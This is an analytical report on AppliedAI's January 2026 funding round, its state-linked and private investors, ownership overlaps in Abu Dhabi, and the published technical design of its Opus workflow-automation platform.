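# AppliedAI's January 2026 funding round, led by Mubadala and Arbor Ventures, and the Opus platform it pays for

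## The January 2026 round and the company behind it

AppliedAI is an Abu Dhabi software company. Its product, Opus, automates document-heavy office work in regulated industries, meaning sectors such as banking, insurance and health care whose firms must account to a supervisor for how they make decisions. On 22 January 2026 the company announced that it had closed a "Pre-Series B" funding round. Two investors led it. One was the MENA Venture Capital Fund of Mubadala, a sovereign investor: a state-owned body that invests public wealth, in this case Abu Dhabi's, with a portfolio of about $330 billion. The other was Arbor Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs business software, financial technology and AI companies. (Both names invite confusion. This Opus has nothing to do with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, and AppliedAI is not the German organisation appliedAI.)

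In the fullest copy of the announcement, Mid-East.info's *Accelerating AI Transformation* (2026), AppliedAI wrote that the investment would support the global scale-up of Opus. Gad (2026), in *Applied AI closes pre-Series B round to accelerate global expansion*, reported that purpose the same day and added another, deeper deployments at large organisations. AppliedAI did not disclose the amount invested, the valuation, the investors' stake or their rights over its decisions. Wamda's *AppliedAI raises pre-Series B to scale enterprise AI platform* gave the sum as "an unknown value".

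Outsiders can't calculate what share of the company the January 2026 investors got, because the announcement would fit an investment of $5 million as well as one of $50 million. For the Series A round of February 2025, AppliedAI said it raised $55 million at a valuation of $300 million before the new money. If all $55 million bought new shares, those investors together got about 15 per cent of the company (55 divided by 355).

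Many outlets covered the round, but not independently. Zawya and Wamda printed the press release nearly whole. Joseph's *AppliedAI secures investment from Mubadala and Arbor Ventures* follows it almost word for word. Gulf News' *Mubadala and Arbor back AppliedAI to scale its Opus platform* rewrites it and adds one sentence on the missing financial terms. Middle East AI News' *AppliedAI closes Pre-Series B funding round* repeats the release's points and carries a note that AI helped to write the article. Zawya, Wamda and Gulf News all quote the same three people: AppliedAI's founder, a Mubadala executive and an Arbor partner. They quote no customer or outside analyst. For anything beyond the fact of the round, these articles therefore amount to a single source that has an interest in the matter.

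### What a Pre-Series B round is

Start-ups usually raise money in rounds called pre-seed, seed, Series A, Series B and Series C, in that order. AngelList's *Round* notes that labels for in-between rounds have multiplied in recent years. One of them is "pre-Series B", an investment made between a company's Series A and Series B that is often smaller than either.

The nearest category with good data is the bridge round. Unlike a primary round such as a Series B, a bridge round usually doesn't put a new price on the company (Dowd, 2025, *More VC cash is going to bridge rounds*). Instead, the company issues convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a later event, or existing investors top up the previous round. Among start-ups that use Carta, the ownership-records firm Dowd writes for, bridge rounds brought in 16.6 per cent of all venture money in the second quarter of 2025,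 up from 11.8 per cent a year before. For companies at the Series A stage, where AppliedAI then stood, the share was 22.5 per cent.

The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of bridge financing* (2025) gives two reasons companies raise such rounds. Some need to pay their staff until they reach the milestones that the next big round requires, while others want to spend on growth and reach those milestones sooner. AppliedAI gave the growth reason, as almost any company would. Dowd puts the median wait between primary rounds at 696 days, but AppliedAI came back to investors after about eleven months. Either eager investors or fast spending could explain the shorter wait. If each of its 350 employees cost an assumed $100,000 a year, payroll alone would take $35 million annually, compared with a Series A of $55 million. AppliedAI has not said how much of its payroll its revenue covers.

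The form of the deal would be more informative. An investor who buys shares outright needs a valuation, so an institution usually leads such a deal, according to DLA Piper. The institution may value the company below the last round, level with it, or a little above. It may also get better terms than usual, such as the right to keep its percentage in later rounds or to make the company buy its shares back. This round had two institutional leads, so it was more likely a sale of shares at a set price, but that is a guess. Calling a round a bridge is not in itself a sign of trouble. Marc Schröder, who runs the venture fund MGV, told Dowd that bridge rounds carry less stigma than they used to because they have become common.

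### The company before Opus

Arya Bolurfrushan, the founder and chief executive, worked in finance and oil before AI. He told EnterpriseAM's *AppliedAI’s Arya Bolurfrushan takes us through how his company addresses AI “pilotitis”* that he was born in New York, grew up in the United Arab Emirates, studied at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, and worked at Goldman Sachs. He was later chief financial officer of RAK Petroleum and took it public in Oslo at 29, according to Investopia's *Arya Bolurfrushan*. Around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, he planned an AI investment fund but found no company that did what he wanted, so he started one. Entrepreneur Middle East's *AI Excellence Spotlight* also names Phillip Kingston, the chief technology officer, as a co-founder, though most coverage mentions only Bolurfrushan.

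The early company kept some of the fund's approach. A profile on the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's site describes a firm with "a private equity mindset" that would invest in document-heavy businesses, apply its AI to them and profit from the better margins, which is a very different business from selling software.

The Applied AI Company (2022), as it then called itself, gave September 2021 as its founding date. Sources disagree about where it was founded. Wamda and Middle East AI News put the founding in the United States, and the company specifies San Francisco in a note at the end of the January release. A release that Wamda (2025) carried a year earlier put it in London, as did Enterprise's *AppliedAI secures USD 55 mn Series A funding round* (2025). Most of these reports would fit together if Bolurfrushan founded the company in the United States, ran it from London and moved it to Abu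 Dhabi in 2022. Enterprise gives government grants as the reason for the move.

AppliedAI's listed headquarters has since changed again. In April 2026 TechNode Global still called the company Abu Dhabi-headquartered when reporting its new Asian offices and a second version of Opus. By December 2026 AppliedAI listed its headquarters as Austin, Texas, with about 400 people, although the January announcement had presented the company as an emerging "AI national champion in Abu Dhabi".

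Tech.eu's *Reimagining regulated industries, The Applied AI Company raises $42 million* (2022) reported that the company, which had 44 staff, raised $42 million in seed money in November 2022. About a week later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read, write and follow instructions. AppliedAI had by then built around 16 smaller models of its own, and Bolurfrushan told the podcast FWDstart in autumn 2025 that it had to throw many of them away. In 2023 the company hired the consultants EY-Parthenon to help it choose a direction. EY's *How a strategic approach helped AppliedAI scale up* reports that AppliedAI then decided to be a product company, starting with insurance, followed by banking and health care.

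### A disputed insurance claim

The clearest example of the work that Opus takes over also comes from insurance. Bolurfrushan described to FWDstart what happens when an American health insurer refuses to pay a patient's claim. In nearly every state, he said, an independent physician must then judge whether the treatment was medically necessary. The records from everyone who ever treated the patient arrive as a single file, which can run to 30,000 pages, full of duplicates and with three or four different dates on a page.

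No doctor can read that, so the file goes by email to a firm abroad, whose staff put the pages in order and write a summary for the physician. This is business process outsourcing (BPO), which means paying another firm to do routine office work. AppliedAI's first product, Deep Doc, competed for this work, though customers were not told it was AI. By Bolurfrushan's figures, the outsourcers charged 18 to 36 cents a page, took about 48 hours and were about 90 per cent accurate. Deep Doc cost 5 to 15 cents a page, took less than a day and was 94 per cent accurate.

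The steps from the raw file to the physician's decision form a workflow, a set of tasks in a fixed order that turns given inputs into given outputs. Opus stores workflows as directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which each task is a point and the points are joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. The company's research paper on the method, *Opus*, starts from an "Intention", a structured statement of the workflow's input, process and output. Here that would be the medical file, the rules for judging necessity, and a reasoned decision.

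The Work Knowledge Graph (WKG), used in writing workflows, is AppliedAI's private database of tasks and the order in which they followed one another in past workflows. The Large Work Model (LWM) is the company's name for an LLM it has fine-tuned, or trained further, to write workflows. Once a workflow exists, AI agents can do many of its tasks. An AI agent is an LLM set up to carry out a task in several steps with software tools. For example, it might open the file, find every page about a back injury, draft the summary and save it in the insurer's system.

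When AppliedAI first ran generative models on the medical files, the models summarised them without sorting the pages first. The engineers thought this was a mistake, then realised that people had sorted the pages only so that a human could summarise them, and that a summary with links to the original pages needs no sorting. Bolurfrushan says sorting had made up about 80 per cent of the $5 billion that Americans spend on this work, and that the job went from a day to five minutes. These figures are his own, but the reasoning behind them is sound and explains why the company urges customers to redesign a process before automating it.

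A person still has to answer for the outcome. At a human review step, someone must accept, correct or reject a result before the work continues. Bolurfrushan wants these steps in the middle of a workflow as well as at the end, because a reviewer who sees only the final product has to search for errors that have accumulated along the way. Even if each of 75 consecutive steps were right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right less than half the time.

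There must also be an audit trail, a record of who or what did each thing and when, so that a supervisor or the patient's lawyer can later work out why the insurer refused. AppliedAI says Opus timestamps every action, approval and override.

### Opus goes on general sale

AppliedAI now dates the launch of Opus to 2025, but it announced the platform in December 2024, with test results that Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi-based AppliedAI announces world’s first 'Large Work Model'* reported. SiliconANGLE's *AppliedAI’s Opus makes compliant and reliable agentic automation available to every company* (2025), published on 14 October, reported that any business could now sign up for Opus and build workflows without help. Until then the company had worked more like a consultancy, offering Opus to select customers and closely supervising each installation. Opus now came in two versions, Opus Cloud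 for companies of all sizes and Opus Enterprise with dedicated support for large ones.

SiliconANGLE drew mainly on the company's release of the same day, but it also asked an outsider, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research. He thought AppliedAI's Middle Eastern origin might make it a more agreeable partner for companies in the region, but he did not address how well the technology works. Bolurfrushan was franker about that on the podcast, where he said the self-serve version had gone into beta on 1 October and "has bugs". He expected it to be stable in a month.

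### What the announcement claims

AppliedAI's January release said that "the majority of Opus pilots" had moved into production, that is, from trial use into a customer's daily operations. The company's October release cited a 2025 MIT report's finding that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots fail. If that figure is right, AppliedAI's record would be remarkable. But the company gave no number of pilots and no definition of production, so "the majority" could mean three out of five or ninety out of a hundred. The self-serve product was also less than four months old in January, so older, closely supervised installations probably account for much of the count. Their success would be weaker evidence of how Opus performs for customers who set it up alone.

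In January AppliedAI claimed sustained "order-of-magnitude" productivity gains, meaning tenfold. In October it had written "up to 20×" and listed examples. One type of outpatient medical coding (turning a doctor's notes into billing codes) went from three minutes to 30 seconds, a factor of six. Answering a medical question in claims adjustment went from ten minutes to one, and an energy procurement process from four hours to ten minutes, a factor of 24. Vendor onboarding at a manufacturer fell from two weeks to five minutes, which looks like a factor of thousands, but most of the two weeks may have been waiting time.

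These are mostly measures of speed, whereas productivity is output per worker or per dollar. The same release put cost savings at 80 per cent, which is a fivefold gain in output per dollar. Bolurfrushan did give output per person for Deep Doc, which rose from about 1,800 pages a day to 8,000, between four and five times as many. A fivefold gain would still be a very large improvement in back-office work, but it is half of what the January release promises.

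AppliedAI's remaining claim is that, across the market, the constraint on adopting AI "has shifted from model capability to institutional readiness". In other words, the models are good enough, but security, regulation and companies' own habits hold back adoption. Bolurfrushan calls the result "pilotitis", one trial after another with nothing in daily use, and told EnterpriseAM that the problem is usually one of people and adoption. This view is plausible, and it is convenient for a company that sells controls and oversight. It also weakens the case for AppliedAI's Large Work Model, which the company promoted in December 2024 as better than general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at generating workflows. If general models are now capable enough, customers have less reason to pay for a special one, and the value of Opus has to come from its review steps, its records and its connections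 to the customer's other software.

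## Who the investors are and what ownership records show

A stake in AppliedAI is a tiny part of Mubadala's portfolio. Mubadala reported assets of $385 billion in its 2025 results, carried by Zawya, up 17 per cent in a year. The $330 billion figure in AppliedAI's announcement matches the total before that growth. Mubadala invested $39 billion during the year, or about $107 million a day. If it had put $50 million into the January round, that would have been about half a day's investment. Mubadala's size therefore doesn't show how much it expects from AppliedAI.

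Mubadala describes itself as a global investment business that seeks financial returns in support of the government's aim of a diversified economy. The description comes from its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, a report on how it follows a voluntary code of conduct for sovereign funds. It began as a business development company and says it shifted towards returns in 2017, when it took over the government's shareholdings in two other state companies. Since 2021 it has not published annual revenue or profit, only average returns over longer periods. These were 10.7 per cent a year over five years and 10.3 per cent over ten.

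The AppliedAI stake seems to belong to Mubadala's development side. Ali Eid AlMheiri, the executive who spoke for Mubadala in the January release, works in its UAE Investments Platform. Mubadala reports this platform's benefits to the country as well as its returns. By its count, the platform contributed 45 billion dirhams (about $12 billion) to GDP in 2025, equivalent to 5.7 per cent of Abu Dhabi's non-oil economy, and supported 98,000 jobs directly or indirectly. An executive there has good reason to want AppliedAI both to make money and to hire in Abu Dhabi.

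### The MENA Venture Capital Fund

The best guide to the size of the fund that invested dates from 2019. Private Equity Wire reported that year that Mubadala Capital, the group's asset management arm, had launched technology funds for the Middle East and North Africa with $250 million in total. Of this, $150 million was for stakes in other firms' venture funds and $100 million was for direct investments in early-stage companies. The target was 15 companies, according to the launch announcement on Zawya, and all had to commit to Hub71, Abu Dhabi's centre for start-ups.

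That averages $6.7 million per company, which would have bought less than 2 per cent of AppliedAI at its valuation after the Series A. The 2026 fund may be a successor with more money, or a separate fund. It now comes under the UAE Investments Platform, and Middle East AI News also calls it "VentureMENA".

It still does both jobs. Three months after the AppliedAI round, it invested in a new Middle East and Africa fund run by the venture firm Speedinvest. In a release published by Wamda (2026), AlMheiri described that investment as part of a commitment to "ADGM-anchored managers" who support growth in the UAE. ADGM is Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, so location, which was a condition in 2019, evidently still matters.

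Mubadala also backs start-ups by other routes. Mubadala Capital's *Venture Capital* describes a separate team that has invested in more than 100 technology and health care companies since 2016. EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala invests in VentureSouq's latest fund* reports that Mubadala invested in the Gulf venture firm's second financial technology fund, again without disclosing the amount. Wamda names Mubadala itself as the lead investor in two much larger deals of 2026. Property Finder, a property listings company, raised $170 million five days after AppliedAI's announcement, and the mobility company Moove raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.1 billion. By comparison, AppliedAI's round looks like a minor investment by a small part of Mubadala.

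### Arbor Ventures and the reasons for investing

Arbor Ventures is the private investor of the two, so its decision is easier to read as a bet on profit. Arbor partner Khaled Lababidi said in the release on Wamda that AppliedAI stood where three trends met: companies adopting AI, more complex regulation, and the need to change how operations run. He also cited the company's "proven ability to deploy at scale with Fortune 500 clients" but named none of them.

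AlMheiri gave a different kind of reason, saying that Mubadala wants to help "local champions" lead internationally and that AppliedAI could set new standards in innovation and responsible AI. He praised Opus as scalable and secure but said nothing about sales. Of the two statements, only Lababidi's includes a checkable claim about customers.

Both men were promoting an investment they had just made. But investors can normally read a company's contracts and call its customers before they pay, and outsiders can't, so the decision to invest provides some information that the press statement does not. It provides more when the investors are new, because existing shareholders sometimes put in money to protect what they have already spent. Neither Arbor nor Mubadala's fund was among the named investors in the Series A, so they probably had no earlier investment to protect.

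There are two small reasons to think Mubadala may have had a stake in AppliedAI before this round. AlMheiri spoke of "our investments in AppliedAI", and the plural may be loose wording or may refer to an earlier stake. Also, Middle East Venture Partners (MEVP), which bought into AppliedAI in 2025, was among the first venture firms to which Mubadala committed money in 2019. If MEVP invested in AppliedAI through the fund Mubadala had backed, Mubadala already owned a small part of the company indirectly.

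### The Series A and its arithmetic

AppliedAI announced its Series A on 11 February 2025, according to the dates in Wamda's list of stories about the company. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that specialises in AI, led the round. The American venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners and the Emirati telecoms group e& also took part. AppliedAI counts e& as a "strategic partner" as well as a shareholder.

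MEVP joined in June. In its release on Zawya, it said its investment completed an "oversubscribed" round of $55 million, meaning that investors had offered more than the company wanted to take. The February announcement gave the same total, so it presumably counted money that had not yet arrived. Some later coverage dates the whole Series A to June, but both announcements describe the same round, and adding them together would count the same money twice.

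The $55 million raised the company's value on paper from $300 million to $355 million and gave the new investors a 15.5 per cent stake. The split of that stake among G42, Bessemer, e& and MEVP is not public.

This assumes that all the money bought new shares, but in many rounds founders or early employees also sell some of their own. If they had sold $10 million worth in this round, the company would have received $45 million and been worth $345 million afterwards, and the investors would have owned 55 ÷ 345, or 15.9 per cent. Their stake would hardly change, but the company would have 18 per cent less to spend.

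The same calculation gives the January 2026 investors a share of *I* ÷ (*V* + *I*), where *I* is the amount they invested and *V* is the company's value beforehand. AppliedAI disclosed neither number, so the table shows how the share varies over a plausible range.

| Amount invested in 2026 | If worth $250m beforehand | If worth $355m beforehand | If worth $700m beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
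| $50 million | 16.7% | 12.3% | 6.7% |

The middle column depends on the price having stayed the same since the Series A, and there is no good reason to assume it did. Over those eleven months AppliedAI put Opus on general sale and, by its own account, moved most pilots into daily use, which should have raised the price. But the general models from large AI companies also improved a great deal, and any competitor can build on them, which could have lowered it. If the investors bought convertible notes, they may not have set a price at all.

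The $355 million figure is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, not an offer for the whole company. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back first if the company is sold at a low price, which makes their shares worth more than those of founders and employees. Applying the price of the newest shares to every share therefore overstates the company's value.

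The following year, in February 2026, OPAQUE (2026), a San Francisco company whose software lets businesses run AI on sensitive data, raised $24 million in a Series B at a valuation of about $300 million, including the new money. Its investors got roughly 8 per cent. An American venture firm led the round, and the Advanced Technology Research Council, which is also from Abu Dhabi, took part. AppliedAI was therefore valued more highly at its Series A than OPAQUE was at its Series B. This single comparison can't show whether AppliedAI had better prospects or its investors had more reasons to pay.

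### G42, Mubadala and the hospital group M42

G42 and Mubadala, which led or co-led AppliedAI's last two rounds, also jointly own a health care company, M42. G42 announced that the two would merge their health businesses, G42 Healthcare and Mubadala Health, and they launched the merged company in April 2023 with a joint release on Zawya. A company brochure (M42, 2026) names both as shareholders but doesn't give their percentages. M42 has 480 facilities in 26 countries and about 20,000 employees, and its hospitals include Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi.

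This matters because an M42 hospital supplied process data for one of the research papers on Opus. The hospital was not an independent partner, because its two owners both have a financial interest in AppliedAI's success. That interest could affect the paper much more if the hospital judged whether the software did a job well than if it only described how its own staff do the job, which leaves little room for favouritism.

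The ownership records establish only that the hospital and AppliedAI share owners. Nothing in the public record suggests that either owner told the hospital to work with AppliedAI. G42 could just as easily have decided to invest after hearing good reports from M42's hospitals.

Such overlaps are common in Abu Dhabi because the same few institutions do much of the investing. G42 owned 70.5 per cent of Presight, a listed AI company, before selling about 2 per cent of it in 2025. Presight and the venture firm Shorooq Partners run a $100 million AI fund, which had backed five start-ups by February 2026 (Gad, 2026, *Presight-Shorooq $100mn global AI innovation fund backs five startups*). Shorooq also co-led a $30 million round for the payments company Qlub in July 2025, and Wamda lists e& and Mubadala among Qlub's other backers. An Abu Dhabi start-up that wanted a local hospital with no connection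 to its investors would have few to choose from. The overlap with M42 is therefore unsurprising, but that doesn't make the hospital more independent.

### Two ways to read state-linked money

State-linked investors may be good owners for a company like AppliedAI. The law firm Ashurst notes that the Gulf's sovereign funds, which have a lot of money to invest, have provided most of the capital for start-ups in the Middle East. An ordinary venture fund has to return its backers' money after about ten years, so it pushes companies to grow fast and then sell or list their shares. Mubadala is under less pressure to do this and measures its performance over five and ten years. Banks and hospitals are slow customers because they have to review a new system's security and satisfy a regulator before they can rely on it, so a company that sells to them needs owners who can wait.

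Those owners can also provide a first market. AppliedAI can fill its Work Knowledge Graph only if organisations let it see their processes. A young company has trouble getting that access from strangers, but a shareholder that also owns hospitals can make an introduction.

On the less flattering reading, such investors are buying something besides a share of future profits. O’Neill reported in *Mubadala sets a model for Middle East wealth funds*, an article for the finance magazine *Euromoney* from the years after the Arab Spring, that companies wanting Mubadala's money were expected to bring something else to Abu Dhabi. Mubadala's stated mandate has since moved towards returns, so the article is a poor guide to the group as a whole, but it fits what AlMheiri said about AppliedAI in 2026. If Mubadala values having a successful AI company in the emirate for its own sake, it can sensibly pay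 more for the shares than they would be worth to anyone else, and the price then overstates what the business is likely to earn.

Similarly, revenue from customers whose owners hold AppliedAI shares is real, but it is weak evidence that unaffiliated customers, such as an insurer in Ohio, will buy Opus. A hospital with such owners might choose Opus on its merits, or it might choose Opus over a product it would have preferred in an open tender.

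Both readings can be true. Patient owners make AppliedAI more likely to survive the next five years, which matters to a bank about to build its processes on Opus, but they do little to show that Opus works. An unrelated insurer that compared Opus with its rivals, paid full price and then renewed would be better evidence of that than either funding round. AppliedAI reports deployments in the United States and Europe, so it may well have such customers. The most useful figure would be the share of revenue from customers that have no owner in common with AppliedAI, but the company has not published it.

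Abu Dhabi's industrial policy can't explain why Bessemer, a private investor, joined the Series A. Arbor, also private, co-led the January round. But joining a round is a smaller commitment than leading it and setting its terms, and neither Bessemer's nor Arbor's contribution is public. MEVP is private too and manages more than $300 million, some of which came from Mubadala.

If Mubadala paid extra for a local champion, it may not have got quite what it wanted, because within eleven months AppliedAI was listing its headquarters in Austin. The move makes sense for a company that sells to American insurers and hospitals, and AppliedAI may have kept most of its staff where they were. Investors who care about location can write it into the contract, for instance by requiring a minimum number of local jobs. AppliedAI has not disclosed whether Mubadala did so.

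### Other Gulf AI deals of 2026

AppliedAI had already raised a lot by Gulf standards. The Saudi AI company Lucidya closed a $30 million Series B in July 2025, the largest such raise by an AI company in the kingdom, according to Bloomberg's *Aramco’s VC Arm Backs Record AI Funding Round for Saudi Startup* (2025). AppliedAI had announced an earlier-stage round nearly twice that size five months before.

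In June 2026, CNTXT AI, a UAE company that helps organisations build AI systems while keeping control of their data, raised $60 million. Wamda's *CNTXT AI closes $60 million Series A to deploy secure AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that one of the two lead investors was AI71, an Abu Dhabi company that had bought the founder's last start-up. That relationship is at least as close as any between AppliedAI and its backers.

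Unlike AppliedAI's round, the $30 million round for 1001, which makes AI systems for airports, ports and energy companies, was led by an American firm, Lux Capital. A company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund also invested but did not lead (Wamda's *1001 closes $30 million Series A to build sovereign AI in GCC* (2026) lists the investors). Lux, General Catalyst and another early backer invested in both this round and 1001's $9 million seed round eight months earlier. A round led by Lux is a stronger sign of commercial promise than one led by a local sovereign fund, because Lux isn't also trying to develop a national economy.

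Algebra AI, which builds and runs AI workflows for other companies, is the closest to AppliedAI in what it sells. Wamda's *Algebra AI secures $7 million to deliver managed AI services* (2026) reports that it launched in June with $7 million from four investors. Its customers are mid-sized firms in finance, food, distribution and manufacturing, which it considers too big for off-the-shelf tools and too small for the systems that large enterprises buy. Opus Cloud is also open to companies of that size, so the two may compete. Algebra AI runs the workflows for its customers, much as AppliedAI did before it let customers build their own.

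All these companies published how much they raised, but neither CNTXT AI nor 1001 gave a valuation. It was therefore ordinary for AppliedAI to leave out its valuation in January, but less ordinary to leave out the amount. Start-ups like to announce large amounts, so the omission faintly suggests that this round was small.

Two other deals are on a different scale. Khan (2026) reports in *Alpha Dhabi commits $1bn for global AI investments* that the Abu Dhabi holding company Alpha Dhabi committed $1 billion in October 2026 to AI investments around the world, through a fund called Alpha Wave III. That money is for many companies, so it is a better indication of how much capital is available to AI start-ups than of the price of any one. A month earlier Mubadala had agreed with Together AI, a San Francisco company, to look for investments in the UAE's AI companies and infrastructure. Khan (2026)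 reports in *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities* that Together AI is also opening an office in Abu Dhabi, so Mubadala's partnership again came with a local presence.

Mubadala's biggest AI commitments are in computing infrastructure. In 2025 it put more money into MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company that joined BlackRock and others in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers and is helping to build a large AI campus near Paris. Through AppliedAI, Mubadala is also investing in software that businesses use every day, probably for a tiny fraction of the cost.

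### Financing since January

AppliedAI appears to have announced no further round between January and early December 2026. Its known fundraising is therefore $97 million from the seed round and Series A, plus whatever it raised in January. It could also have borrowed money or sold more notes to existing shareholders without announcing it.

The lack of a Series B so far is not a bad sign in itself, since the median wait between full rounds, counted from February 2025, would end in January 2027. But the company has since opened offices in Asia and grown to about 400 staff. Unless revenue covers most of the larger payroll, AppliedAI will have to raise more money before long, and a priced Series B would finally show how much investors think Opus is worth.

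## Technical papers: how Opus designs a workflow

AppliedAI keeps the code of Opus private but has published part of its design. AppliedAI's *Research from the Opus team* lists four papers, posted between November 2024 and November 2025. The earliest, dated 12 November 2024, describes how the first published form of the system turns a client's documents into a finished workflow, but not how the workflow runs. According to AppliedAI's *The next generation of Opus is here* (2026), the company has since rebuilt every core component for a version it began releasing in May 2026. The 2024 paper therefore explains the ideas behind Opus but may not match the current product.

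The researchers start from the problem that general LLMs have little information about most office work. Outsourcing firms keep their procedures private, and much of what their experienced staff know has never been written down. An LLM asked to design a medical coding process may therefore produce a plausible one that no hospital would use. The 2024 *Opus* paper proposes looking up how organisations have done similar work and adding the results to the model's prompt. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a store of information and gives the results to an LLM along with the request. Opus retrieves pieces of a graph instead of the passages of text used in most such systems.

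In the researchers' terms, a workflow consists of tasks, which consist of instructions. An instruction can be a piece of code, a call to an AI model or a review by a human expert. In the disputed insurance claim, "summarise the medical file" would be a task, with instructions to read the scanned pages, ask a model for a summary and have a nurse check it. The nurse's check could instead be a separate task, and this choice matters because a later step can drop whole tasks.

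### Working out what the client wants

The client must provide an input, such as the medical file, and either an example of the finished output or documents that explain the process, such as a manual for training outsourced staff, or both. Software for each kind of material turns it into a vector, a list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings have similar vectors. An attention network, which learns which parts of the data are relevant to which others, then combines these vectors into one, the encoded Intention.

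The same network has to fill in whatever the client left out. If the insurer supplies a medical file and a finished decision but no manual, the network infers the process. A decoder then turns the encoded Intention back into structured text.

Inferring a process from examples is risky because a single refused claim doesn't show which of several rules caused the refusal, or under what conditions the insurer would have paid. Every later step builds on this inference, so a client in a regulated industry should read the decoded text carefully before going further.

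AppliedAI's researchers developed this stage in the February 2025 *Opus* paper, where an Intention is a triple (*i*, *p*, *o*) of input, process and output. They call an Intention complete when it has enough information on all three to build the workflow, and mixed when the client's documents describe several jobs that each need their own Intention. For example, an insurer's manual might cover both reviewing disputed claims and paying approved ones. The system also must encode the same item differently depending on its role, since a medical record may be the input to one process and the output of another.

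The 2025 design encodes each document separately, using existing models such as RoBERTa for text and InternViT for images. For a page that contains both, it also encodes the position of each word and picture. It then relates documents of the same kind to one another, combines the different kinds, and generates Intentions one at a time. It stops when a trained classifier labels the list complete, when a new Intention is too similar to an earlier one, or when the list reaches a fixed maximum length. The researchers expect one to five Intentions in a typical case.

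The similarity rule can reject a distinct job as a duplicate because it averages the similarity of the inputs, the processes and the outputs. Suppose an insurer has a standard review and an urgent review, with identical inputs and outputs (similarity 1) but quite different steps (similarity 0.4). The average is 0.8, so with a cut-off of 0.75 the system would reject the urgent review and stop, missing any further jobs in the manual. The researchers don't give the cut-off they use.

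This part of the system alone would have about 27.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Doubling the length of the documents would also roughly quadruple the computing needed to relate them to one another. A 30,000-page medical file would therefore be a poor sample input unless someone trimmed it first, and the researchers suggest compressing documents. They describe the architecture and training procedure in detail but report no experiments, so the paper doesn't show how often the system identifies the right Intention.

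### Searching the Work Knowledge Graph

Each point in the Work Knowledge Graph, as the 2024 paper describes it, is a task with a title, a description, an industry and a record of the ways organisations have carried it out. An arrow runs from one task to another if the second came directly after the first in at least one past workflow. The arrow's weight is

*w* = 1 − exp(−*λn*)

where *n* counts how often the two tasks have followed one another, and *λ*, a number above 0 and up to 1, sets how quickly the weight rises. With *λ* = 0.1, one occurrence gives a weight of about 0.10, ten give 0.63 and thirty give 0.95. The curve flattens because the first few repetitions reveal a habit, while the three-hundredth adds almost nothing. Strictly, *n* counts distinct pairs of task versions, so running the same script a thousand times doesn't raise it.

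The weight doesn't reflect how often a different task followed the first one. It is 0.95 whether a review followed a summary in all 30 cases on record or in 30 out of 3,000. A common sequence also isn't always a good one, since many firms may have copied the same bad practice.

To find relevant tasks, the system calculates the cosine similarity between the encoded Intention and each task's vector. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. The system keeps every task whose score passes a threshold.

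It then sorts these tasks into groups of neighbours and links each group into a tree, using arrows and, where needed, extra tasks from the graph. The extra tasks help because a necessary step may look nothing like the client's request. For example, "check that the policy was in force" doesn't much resemble a request to judge medical necessity, but it may lie on the route between two tasks that do.

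The tree can also leave out steps. The researchers call it a minimum spanning tree but ignore the arrows' weights at this stage, so they presumably mean the tree with the fewest links. Suppose some past workflows went straight from summary to decision, and others had a review in between. The tree needs only the direct arrow to join the summary to the decision. Unless the similarity search found the review separately, it won't reach the model that writes the workflow.

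### Where the graph came from

Bolurfrushan told FWDstart that AppliedAI first tried to buy a map of business processes and approached many leading firms, but none had one they would share. The company therefore began making its own through what it calls the Opus Data Project. Entrepreneur Middle East credits Kingston with leading that project and the development of the graph and the Large Work Model.

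AppliedAI estimates that about 2.7 million business processes exist and that they account for some 80 per cent of jobs. Bolurfrushan said in autumn 2025 that the company had mapped 1.4 to 1.5 million of them. But in December 2026 its home page, *Rewire your enterprise with AI*, gave a lower number, 1,297,221, which is 48 per cent of the estimated total. The figure was already about 1.3 million in October 2025, so either the graph has hardly grown in fourteen months or the company has not updated the count.

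AppliedAI is also unclear about what it is counting. Bolurfrushan described each point in the graph as a whole workflow, whereas in the 2024 paper each point is a task. In its October 2025 release, AppliedAI wrote of "integration proven across 1.3 million real-world processes", but its home page describes Opus as "indexing" them, and listing a process is much easier than proving that software works with it.

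The researchers wrote in 2024 that they were leaving out how they designed and manage the graph. Documenting 1.3 million processes at an hour each would take one person about 650 years of full-time work, so software probably collected or wrote most of the entries. That would be a problem if LLMs wrote them from public documents, because the graph is meant to supply private knowledge that LLMs lack. Healthpoint, the M42 hospital that worked with AppliedAI on the 2024 paper, did provide such knowledge by showing the researchers how its staff code thousands of outpatient cases a day.

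Customers may be another source. According to the 2024 paper, the graph draws on workflows from many industries and on the use of Opus itself. But *Opus by AppliedAI*, a product profile, says a customer's data will improve only that customer's own future workflows. Both statements could be true if AppliedAI keeps what it learns from each customer separate, or the policy may have changed. Either way, an insurer that keeps its methods private can't also benefit from what the system learns from its competitors.

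Bolurfrushan argues that the graph is feasible because human work is finite, and there are only so many ways to pay an invoice. This is reasonable, and a map of the common ways would save a lot of repeated effort. But he concedes that the last 20 per cent of every process is unique to the organisation, and in regulated work that may be the hardest part. The 2024 paper describes hospitals that adapt the American Medical Association's coding guidelines in ways that are difficult to formalise.

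### Writing the task sequences

The system then turns each tree into text. It follows one branch to its end, returns to the last fork and takes the next branch, writing out each task as it goes. The Large Work Model takes this text and the decoded Intention and writes a sequence of tasks leading from the client's input to the desired output. It does this once for each tree, so five matching parts of the graph produce five candidate sequences.

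The model can draw on its training to add tasks that aren't in the tree. This is necessary because past workflows will seldom cover a new job completely. But an added task may have no precedent, and the model may have made it up. The system can identify which tasks came from the tree, so it could mark the others for a person to check first.

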